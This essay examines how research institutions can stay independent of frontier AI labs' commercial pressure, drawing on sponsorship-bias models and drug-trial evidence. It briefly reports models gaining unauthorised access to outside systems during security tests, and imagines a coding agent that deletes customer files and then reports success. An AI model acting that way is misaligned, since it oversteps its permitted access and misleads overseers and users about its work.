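# How to design institutions that protect AI research from the commercial pressure of frontier labs

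## What has to be protected, and from whom

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, which can write software, answer questions and prove theorems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many researchers outside these companies study whether the models follow instructions, how they fail and what they could help a criminal do. That work usually needs something that only the labs can supply, and some of its results are bad for the labs' business. The problem for anyone founding a research institution is how to let people reach such results, publish them and keep working afterwards.

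### What a finding can cost

A lab earns its money by selling the use of its models. Individuals pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot, and businesses pay by volume when their own software uses a model. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of that year. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $50 billion by October, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

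The bills are larger still and much harder to change. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found $750 billion of computing commitments in it; Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the figure at roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Anthropic has $131 billion of cash on hand by Mowshowitz's count, but a company with obligations like these needs its sales to keep growing for years, and anything that slows that growth is expensive.

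Frontier labs have a stake in what researchers find. A sponsor is anyone who pays for research or supplies something essential to it, and who gains or loses by the result. A lab that lends a university team access to a model is a sponsor, even if it never pays the team anything. An unwelcome finding is a result that, if published, would lose the sponsor money, damage its reputation or limit its freedom of action.

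The most obvious cost is lost sales. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the US Department of War over limits on the use of its models could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). That dispute was about terms of use, not a safety finding. But if it might make buyers hesitate, good evidence that a model wrecks databases presumably would too.

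A finding can also delay a release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Opinion inside the companies is so divided that one test result could decide whether a model is launched. The sums involved are large. After a US government order against Anthropic in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue.

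Regulation is another source of pressure. Anthropic told investors that its own public stance on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A warning from outsiders, backed by data, gives legislators stronger evidence, and the company can't control how it is worded. The industry already works to be heard by legislators. Its share of the witnesses at AI hearings in Congress has tripled since 2017, while neutral academics have become scarce, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) report on the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field.

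Labs publish a good deal of bad news about themselves. Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk factors and discloses that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development in September 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), and Anthropic has committed to taking in embedded evaluators, outside researchers with access close to an employee's. These concessions are real, but every company that goes public has to list its risks, and an executive's appeal for caution does not replace a measurement that someone else can check. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also describes the danger of rivalry driving labs into a race to the bottom, and a lab that was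 much franker than its rivals would bear the commercial cost alone.

### Five things the labs control

Outside researchers need five things that the labs hold: models, computing power, internal data, jobs and money.

Companies produced over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. The strongest models are not on sale. As Mills reported in November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Outsiders cannot test how that version behaves. Companies also set the terms for using the models they do sell. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of seven leading developers offered outside testers full protection. Their terms of service often prohibited the kind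 of test that safety research requires, and companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws. Testers also cannot assume that they have the same model that was released. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that Meta once entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in LM Arena, a public leaderboard, and that version differed substantially from the one it released.

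Computing power is scarce even inside the labs, where paid work for customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer all compete for the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 percent of the spending on computing went to something other than paying customers. An institute can buy some chips of its own, but it would struggle to keep up. According to the AI Index, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, an institute that bought a cluster and never expanded it would have about one thirty-sixth of its original share of the total after three years.

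Some evidence exists only on a company's own servers, such as what went into the training, how often customers' jobs go wrong and which internal tests a model failed. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about several of the largest systems, including the training code, dataset size and training time. Developers point to their own red teaming, in which staff try to make a model misbehave. But in early 2025 they were not releasing these tests in a form that others could repeat, so neither governments nor independent researchers could check the results.

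The prospect of a job at a lab can also put pressure on researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay for the most sought-after researchers has reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Industry already employs a large share of the field, so a young scientist who studies the labs is studying several likely future employers. Because top researchers are scarce, they also have some power over the labs. Curi describes researchers who used their bargaining power to change company policy, and OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some of them had criticised. But this power belongs to people a lab badly wants to keep, and OpenAI's dismissal of three employees that autumn suggests that it has limits even for staff.

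Money is the most familiar of the five, and it can do damage even when every reported number is accurate. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the arrangement became public on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The score may have been sound, but the contributors had been unable to decide whether to work on those terms, and readers had to trust that the company had behaved properly.

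### Honest findings and rival ideas

The FrontierMath case shows a conflict of interest, which is a tie of money, career or friendship that gives a researcher a reason to prefer one result. A researcher can have a conflict of interest without committing misconduct, but it still threatens research integrity. Research has integrity when researchers base their questions, methods, results and conclusions on evidence and report them in full, whoever gains or loses.

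A field has intellectual diversity when several competing lines of research and methods keep their funding and staff at the same time. This matters because nobody knows in advance which method will miss something important.

An institute can report its results truthfully and still use too narrow a range of methods. If all its researchers test models by grading their answers to questions, every figure they publish may be correct, but they will all miss a model that answers well and behaves badly when it works alone for a week. Varied methods also don't protect researchers from pressure by a funder. If ten small groups use rival methods but each depends on a one-year grant from the same lab, the lab can silence any of them by not renewing that group's grant.

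Mathematics is a current example of the first danger. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026) describes how an AI company can now pick research problems and release a large body of results, around which mathematicians then organise their own work. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of the first conveners shapes who takes part first and who has early access. In October 2026 the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence warned that companies may encourage alignment with their own priorities when they choose the researchers who interpret AI results. Even if all the theorems are true and all the papers are honest, work that shows off the provider's models could get privileged support while other questions become harder to pursue.

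The two goals also compete for the same budget. One big institute can more easily raise an endowment large enough to let it resist a powerful company than eight small ones can, but the eight are more likely to disagree with each other.

### The four abilities

A research institution is independent if it can choose its questions, see the evidence, publish its answers and keep operating afterwards. Independence differs from integrity, which is a property of the work rather than the institution. An independent institute can still do careless research, but one that lacks independence will find it hard to stay honest when a result would harm the interests of somebody powerful.

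The labs' holdings affect all four abilities. Whoever supplies the money can steer the choice of question. What researchers can see depends on their access to models, computing power and internal data. Their right to publish usually depends on the contract that came with the access. Survival depends on next year's money and access, and on whether the staff can annoy the largest employers in their field without harming their careers.

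An institute that has three of the four can still mislead the public because it lacks the fourth. Suppose a retired banker endows an institute for twenty years. Its director wants to know whether a lab's coding agent ever deletes a customer's files and then reports that the job went well. The lab raises no objection, lets the institute publish without prior review, and supplies an ordinary customer account. The staff run 2,000 jobs on it, find no such case, and publish that result. The lab's own logs cover 40 million jobs and contain 4,000 cases, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 2,000 jobs had about an 82 percent chance of turning up nothing. The institute chose its question, published freely and had secure funding, but its honest report left the public with the wrong impression. Neither the staff nor their readers can tell from the report what was missing, because only the logs would have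 shown it.

### Pressure from other quarters

An institution that takes no company money can still come under pressure from governments, which have their own interests and can punish anyone who gets in the way. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Department of War's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Nolan reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic can pay for years of litigation, but a laboratory that depends on an annual government appropriation probably cannot, and it would be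 suing its own funder.

Philanthropists apply gentler pressure, but a donor may own shares in a lab, or renew only the grants that fit one theory of what makes AI dangerous. Every funder has preferences, so a founder has to ask which preferences matter least for the questions the institution will study, and how many separate funders would have to withdraw before it closed.

Research has had six main kinds of home, and each leaves its researchers dependent on somebody different:

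- A company laboratory is a research department that a firm owns, staffs and pays for, as the American telephone company AT&T did with Bell Labs.
- An industry-funded university employs the researchers itself but takes company money for some of their projects, posts or equipment.
- A national laboratory does research for a government, which pays for it and usually owns its buildings and large machines.
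- A self-governing institute on a block grant, such as those of Germany's Max Planck Society, lets its scientists choose their own work with long-term money that the funder gives to the institution as a whole.
- An independent non-profit institute has its own board and no owner, and lives on donations, grants, fees or an endowment.
- A consortium is a body through which several companies or institutions pool money for research that they govern jointly.

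## How a sponsor can change findings without anyone lying

Company-funded drug studies favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do, yet their methods score as well or better on the usual quality checks. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) concludes that misconduct does not drive the difference. Researchers call a measured difference between sponsored and other studies on the same question a sponsorship effect. If honest, competent researchers can produce one, a research institution needs protection against more than fraud, and its founder has to know at which stages of a study a sponsor can influence the findings.

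### From the question to the audience

In *The Science for Profit Model* (2021), Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore used 68 works about eight industries, from tobacco to gambling, to sort what companies did into 19 strategies. They chose some of those works to fill gaps in their list, so it shows the range of strategies but not how common each one is. Several involve concealment or attacks on scientists. But a sponsor can do a lot to change findings through lawful choices about the question, the method, the researcher, publication, the wording of the conclusion, and the audience.

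Coca-Cola spent years paying for research on exercise and body weight. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, point out that the scientists who raised the alarm did not allege fraud or even poor work. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, but evidence for one cause can make another look less important, even to a perfect reasoner. In their worked example, someone believes that sugary drinks alone would push up obesity with probability 0.8, and that inactivity alone would too. New research then raises the figure for inactivity alone to 0.9, and the figure for both causes together from 0.9 to 0.95. If this person's other beliefs stay fixed, including how common obesity is, the figure for sugary drinks alone has to fall to 0.5, even though nobody has produced new evidence about sugary drinks. A frontier lab could get a similar effect by generously funding research on how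 criminals misuse chatbots, which is a real problem, while funding none on what its own agents get wrong.

Once the question is fixed, a sponsor can still influence the method, especially the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can't show that a competitor's drug is better. The choice of statistical test matters too. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p below 0.1) when they measured Facebook's benefits to well-being. Meta's joint project with academics on the 2020 US election, which looked for possible harms, corrected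 strictly for the number of outcomes it tested. People who left the platform cast 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the team reported no significant effect. The result would have counted as significant under the threshold used for benefits. Each rule is defensible, but using the lenient one for benefits and the strict one for harms biases the overall findings in Meta's favor.

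Meta also had a say in who did the election research and how, an arrangement the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". The two academic leads already had ties to the company. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing programme. Meta had to approve every experimental design.

A sponsor can also change findings by choosing which studies to publish. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study in which a measure failed, and they doubt that the bans were the first measure the company tried. Drug companies similarly left unfavourable antidepressant trials unpublished.

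Wording can also change what readers take from a result. Suppose a coding agent deletes customers' files it should have kept in 3 of 50 jobs. A report could truthfully say "the agent completed 94 percent of jobs without data loss" or "the agent destroyed customers' data in about one job out of 17". Whoever has editorial control, the final say over what a report concludes and whether it is published, decides which sentence goes in the summary.

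Finally, a sponsor can influence which findings an audience sees. In 1954 the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research. It later sent physicians a newsletter with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men", according to the National Academies.

Philosophers of science have built formal models of two of these choices, which researchers to support and which results to share. The researchers in these models are all honest, so any false beliefs people end up with can't be due to dishonest research.

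### Paying people who already agree

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner published the first of these models in 2017, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. According to Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, it has three conditions: researchers differ in their methods, the field rewards merit, and a company can choose whom to fund.

The model has 20 researchers who want to know which of two treatments works better. In one set of runs, the better treatment succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. Each researcher tests whichever treatment looks more promising, shares the results with colleagues, and revises their beliefs based on everyone's data. Each researcher's method also has a bias, unknown to the researcher and drawn at random from a bell curve, that makes a treatment look better or worse than it is.

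The company then funds every researcher whose method favors its product by more than a threshold, T. Funding raises a researcher's output by an amount, F. Over time some researchers leave the field and others join. In the simulations, even low values of T and F moved the community away from the better treatment, and the effect was stronger when methods varied more.

Suppose 20 researchers publish one study a year each, and four of them use a method that makes a company's product look good. A fifth of the studies are then favourable. If the company pays those four to run five studies a year each, they publish 20 of the field's 36 studies, or 56 percent, without anyone changing their method or their mind.

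In the model, awarding public grants on merit made the problem worse. The researchers the company funded had published more, so they looked more deserving and won public money as well. Public funding worked better when the funder ignored company-funded work in judging applicants, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that a real funder often could not tell which work a company had funded.

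Holman and Bruner's example is a class of heart drugs. After a heart attack, many patients have extra, irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. Researchers disagreed about whether suppressing these beats would save lives. Drug companies funded the researchers whose work was more likely to lead to a drug they could sell. Studies that used irregular heartbeats as a stand-in for deaths found the drugs worked very well, because they suppressed the beats. Doctors prescribed them without verified evidence that they reduced sudden death, according to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

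The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial counted deaths instead. They enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack and gave 755 of them either encainide or flecainide, and the rest a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo, and 3.6 times as likely to die of an irregular heartbeat. By then, thousands of people had died after taking such drugs.

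It is harder to say how much of this was due to money. The case is usually taken to show that doctors should trust trials over plausible theories about how the body works. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Holman reads it as a case of massive sponsorship bias. Both readings can be right, because a mistaken theory can arise without a sponsor, and company money can then help it spread and crowd out the studies that would refute it.

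Selection by companies should leave traces, such as support concentrated on a few people and a tilt in the topics they study. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, found both in 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted an article as tied to industry if any author had recently worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About half the articles had a tie, but only 21 percent of authors did, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of support. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and sparse in research on platform dynamics. This fits the model but does not prove that money influenced anyone's choice of topic, because researchers whose questions depend more on company data will also have more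 ties.

### Passing on only the studies that suit

The company in Holman and Bruner's model changes which studies exist. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a propagandist who can mislead the public without interfering with the science.

Their scientists compare an old treatment, known to work half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55 percent of the time. The scientists don't know whether the new treatment works 55 percent of the time or only 45 percent. Each has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. Those with a credence above 0.5 try it on a fixed number of patients and share the results. They and the colleagues who hear from them then update their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on new evidence.

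Policy makers don't run experiments. They start out sceptical, with credences below 0.5, and hear from some of the scientists. They also hear from the propagandist, who sees every result but forwards only those in which the new treatment worked less than half the time.

Consider a policy maker whose credence is 0.25. A ten-patient study with six successes raises it to 0.33, and one with four successes lowers it to 0.18. Because the new treatment really is better, studies with six successes are more common, and a policy maker who saw everything would end up with the right belief. But about 26 percent of ten-patient studies will have four successes or fewer by chance alone, and the propagandist makes sure that every policy maker sees all of them. Weatherall and colleagues write the average result of a round as

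new credence = Y_P × Y_S × old credence

where Y_S is the effect of the scientists, always above 1, and Y_P is the effect of the propagandist, always below 1. When the product is less than 1, policy makers grow more confident in the wrong answer. In many of the simulations they became almost certain of it while the scientists agreed on the right one.

Small studies help the propagandist most. If the true success rate is 55 percent, about 13 percent of studies with 100 patients will show a rate below 50 percent, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 studies with 1,000 patients. Policy makers who listen to more scientists are harder to mislead. Adding scientists does not help if policy makers still listen to the same number, because the newcomers also produce misleading results for the propagandist to forward. A long scientific debate can also do harm by giving the propagandist more time.

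In a second version, the propagandist runs honest experiments and publishes only the favourable ones. With a budget for 1,000 patients, its best plan is to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only those where the new treatment failed. Forwarding other people's work is often more effective, though, because it costs less and readers have no reason to distrust the scientists who did it.

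The same thing can happen in AI testing. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of trials, and that 100 honest teams run 50 trials each and publish everything. A typical team sees five failures. The chance that a team sees two or fewer is the sum of the chances of seeing none, one and two:

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸
= 0.0052 + 0.0286 + 0.0779 ≈ 0.112

(The 1,225 is the number of ways to pick two trials out of 50.) So about 11 of the 100 teams will see two failures or fewer. The average number of failures in those teams' studies is

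(0 × 0.0052 + 1 × 0.0286 + 2 × 0.0779) ÷ 0.1117 ≈ 1.65

which is 3.3 percent of 50 trials. If the lab's press office circulates those 11 studies and no others, a reader who pools them will count about 18 failures in 550 trials. The usual margin of error on that figure is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate of 10 percent will seem to be ruled out.

A reader who also hears directly from ten teams chosen at random gets a combined figure of about 6.5 percent, which is better but still much too low. Larger studies would protect readers more. If ten teams had run 500 trials each, the chance of any given team seeing a failure rate of 4 percent or less would be under one in 100,000, and the press office would almost certainly have nothing to send out. A statistician might also suspect from the 11 studies alone that others had been left out. If the true rate were 3.3 percent,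 nearly a quarter of 50-trial studies should have three or more failures, and there would be only about a 6 percent chance that none of the 11 did.

### How far to trust the models

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), highly simplified simulations can show how something could happen. Many philosophers think researchers should check them against data before using them to explain real events or recommend policy. Weatherall and colleagues claim somewhat more for their own simulations, because historians have documented the tobacco industry using the strategies they simulate.

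The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model are idealised, which makes them easier to mislead than real officials in some ways and harder in others. They take whatever the propagandist sends at face value, which a real official reading a tobacco newsletter might not. They can also count a study twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern held. The policy makers also calculate perfectly, whereas real people, as O'Connor and Freeborn note, tend to believe what they hear repeatedly.

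A different problem with Holman and Bruner's model is that the company knows from the start which results each researcher's method tends to favor. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto therefore built a version with 100 researchers in which the company has to learn whom to fund. It funds some researchers, sees who produces results it likes, and funds them again. Over 400 rounds, the company could still disrupt the consensus, and it could even reverse it when methods varied a great deal.

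Both versions also assume that funding raises output. In the later one, only funded researchers produce any results. Some evidence links company money to greater reach. Industry-tied papers about social media get about twice the attention of independent ones, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar advantage in AI. But attention is not output, and companies may pick people who would have done well anyway. The assumption is perhaps more realistic in AI safety than in medicine, because a team without computing power or access to a model often can't do the study. The models are good evidence that honest research is not enough to keep a field on course, but a founder can't use them to work out how far a particular field has drifted.

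### Which remedy acts where

Each remedy acts on only some of the six choices, and a sponsor can often get around it.

| What the sponsor influences | What helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The question | A public body collects companies' money and decides what to study | Companies lobby the public body |
| The method | Independent researchers design the test and publish their plan first | The company has already tried the test in private |
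| The researcher | A lottery picks among sound proposals | The company still funds its favourites directly |
| Publication | Researchers register every study at the start and have a contractual right to publish | The company runs unregistered studies of its own |
| The wording | Researchers keep editorial control and release their data | The company's press release gets more readers than the report |
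| The audience | Reviewers pool all the studies, and funders pay for fewer, larger ones | Busy officials read only what reaches them |

Publishing a study's plan in advance gives only limited protection against a sponsor's influence. One of the Meta election studies disclosed three dozen departures from its plan. Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, and the journal's reviewers did not know about them.

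The models give some support to allocating research funding by lottery. When Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto added a funder that chose researchers at random, the company needed a much more varied field before it could overturn the consensus. But their random funder could afford to support as many researchers as the company could. A public lottery competing with frontier labs would have far less money, so this result probably overstates how much a lottery would help.

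Disclosure, the most common safeguard, stops neither mechanism. When a company selects which researchers to fund, readers of a disclosure statement learn that it paid for one study, but not which researchers it passed over or what they would have found with the same money. Many authors also don't disclose their ties. Of the social media articles that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, 49 percent had a tie that the journals' rules covered, but only 20 percent mentioned one anywhere. Disclosure does help people who study a whole field, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues used past funding statements to trace some of these ties.

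Personal honesty fails as a safeguard because the researchers in both models are already honest. In Holman and Bruner's model, the researchers whom the company funds believe in their methods and report what they find. In the AI testing example, the 11 teams whose studies circulate took no money from the lab, so they have nothing to disclose, and they reported every failure they saw.

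## How far sponsors have shifted findings on drugs, tobacco and fossil fuels

To measure how far sponsors have shifted a field's findings, researchers have to collect many studies of similar questions, sort them by who paid, and compare the results. They have done this often for drugs, occasionally for tobacco, and hardly at all for fossil fuels.

Studies of sponsorship have not always measured the same thing. Some compare numerical results, others compare how researchers described and interpreted those results, and a few compare the topics researchers chose. All of these comparisons can mislead if sponsored studies differ from the rest in something besides funding, which statisticians call a confounder. For example, if a company runs large trials only of drugs that did well in small ones, its large trials will tend to succeed no matter who pays for them.

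### Drug trials sorted by who paid

The largest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They found 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies, and combined the figures where they could. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would too. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

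The review also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83. If the two agreed in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. This difference matters more than its size suggests because product quality can't easily explain it. A better drug should improve both results and conclusions, with no obvious reason for the conclusions to be more favorable than the results. However, the figure rests on only six papers, and its confidence interval (0.70 to 0.98) almost reaches 1, which would mean no difference.

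The review provides little evidence about harms. Only four papers compared findings about side effects, and the confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report reassuring results much more or much less often than other studies. Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence as moderate for results about benefits, low for conclusions and very low for harms. This limits how well the drug record applies to AI safety, where most unwelcome findings are about harms.

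An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), includes a comparison of studies on whether newer contraceptive pills cause more blood clots than older ones. All four company-funded studies found no higher risk, while eight of the nine other studies found a higher risk. Thirteen studies of one kind of pill are not enough to establish how sponsors affect findings about harm in general.

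Across 18 comparisons, Lexchin and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.05 in favour of the sponsor's product (2.98 to 5.51), which looks much larger than Cochrane's 1.27. It doesn't mean that sponsored studies were four times as likely to be favourable, though readers often take it that way. In one of the comparisons, 39 of 40 company-funded studies were favourable, against 89 of 112 others. The shares are 97.5 percent and 79.5 percent, a ratio of 1.23, but the odds are 39 to 1 and about 3.9 to 1, a ratio of 10. If 70 percent of independent studies are favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that about 90 percent of sponsored studies are, which is 1.29 times the independent share. The two reviews therefore roughly agree, and the drop from 4.05 to 1.27 isn't evidence that companies have reformed.

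More recent trials also show a gap. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 heavily cited trials that received company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by companies and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The comparison has no fully independent group, and heavily cited trials are unusual, since successes probably attract more citations than failures.

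Some reviews have found no sponsorship effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria, or with substances that feed them, and found no significant link between the funder and the conclusion. But 32 of the 40 company-funded trials (80 percent) had positive conclusions, compared with seven of the 11 that declared other funding (64 percent). The ratio of 1.26 is almost exactly Cochrane's figure. Eleven trials are too few to reliably detect a difference of this size. A reviewer needs about 130 studies on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 76 percent at the usual threshold for significance.

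### The companies' defence

Drug companies can fairly say that their trials are well run. Of the 13 studies in Lexchin and colleagues' review that compared quality, none found company-funded research to be worse and four found it better. According to the Cochrane review, sponsored studies were also more likely to have satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Poor trials exaggerate the benefits of a treatment by about a third on average, so if sponsored trials are better run, their results should be a little less favourable than those of other trials. Poor methods therefore can't explain why their results are more favourable.

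This defence has a weakness, though, because quality scores cover how researchers carried out a comparison but not whether the comparison was sensible. In trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, 60 percent of company-sponsored studies compared the new treatment with a placebo or with nothing, compared with 21 percent of publicly funded studies. In company-supported trials of anti-inflammatory drugs where the doses didn't match, the sponsor's drug usually had the higher dose. A company selling the antifungal drug fluconazole funded research that compared it with a poorly absorbed form of a rival medicine. Lexchin and colleagues give these examples, and each of the trials could have earned a high score for randomisation and blinding.

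Lisa Bero, the Cochrane review's senior author, said in a University of Sydney statement that researchers have no validated way to detect such biases. An institute that relies on a checklist to judge sponsored work will therefore miss much of the bias.

A more serious defence is that companies fund trials of the products most likely to work. Sponsored trials would then produce favourable results more often because the products were better, and nobody would have been misled. Lexchin and colleagues reply that researchers have not been able to predict trial results in advance. This reply is weak by itself, because a company has usually seen its own early data and drops many products before the large trials start. The US drug regulator's files contain better evidence on this point.

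Independent researchers can be biased too. A professor who has spent a career on one theory has a reason to prefer some results, even without company money. A sponsorship effect is only a difference between sponsored and independent studies, so it doesn't show which are closer to the truth. The Cochrane review states that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, which is a stronger claim than such a comparison can prove. To find out who is wrong, and by how much, researchers need something to check both groups against.

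One exception in the earlier review was a group of 109 trials of treatments for HIV and its complications, where outcomes were no different when industry managed the data. The US National Institutes of Health monitored all of these trials, and shared oversight by a public body may have removed the effect. But industry managed the data in only 11 of the trials, so chance could also explain the result.

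### What the regulator's files contained

Before a company can sell a drug in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. It must register the trials it intends to rely on, state in advance how it will analyse them, and then submit the results and raw data. The FDA therefore has records of trials that the company never published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared those records with what medical journals had published. For the eight oldest drugs, the team used paper files that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

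The files covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials to be positive, and companies or their researchers published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, only three appeared in journals as such, 22 never appeared, and 11 appeared as if they had succeeded. In those 11 trials, the planned main measure had shown no significant benefit, but the article presented a more favourable result as the main one. Nine of the 11 articles left out the planned result.

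Journals published 51 trials, 48 of them (94 percent) with positive results, but the true success rate was 51 percent.

The drugs also seemed stronger in the journals than they were. Effect size here is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the spread of scores among patients. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of about a third. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled each drug's trials, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit.

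Companies' skill at picking drugs and trials likely to succeed can't explain a published success rate of 94 percent. All 12 drugs were good enough to win approval, and the companies had every reason to run only trials that would succeed, yet about half of the trials failed. A company that could foresee the results would hardly have paid for the trials that failed. Such skill might still explain part of the difference between sponsored and independent studies elsewhere.

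This comparison measures which results were published and how they were described. It can't isolate the effect of sponsorship, because companies had paid for all 74 trials. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished. Academics without company money also leave disappointing studies unpublished. But the comparison has a great advantage over the Cochrane review, because it checks articles against the FDA's files, which contain the correct results. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in the risk of selective reporting. The 11 disguised failures suggest that such a check could miss a difference, because a reader can't tell from the article alone that the researchers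 have changed the main measure.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise under the same title, with four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Median number of patients per trial | about 148 | about 440 |
| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported openly | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
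| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The update counts one of the older trials differently from the original article, hence four of 37 and not three of 36.)

The share of failed trials reported openly rose from 11 percent to 47 percent, and the exaggeration fell by half. The exaggeration disappeared when the team counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The remaining problem came from two of the four drugs. The company behind one of them, vilazodone, had run seven trials. Five failed, and only the two that succeeded appeared in journals.

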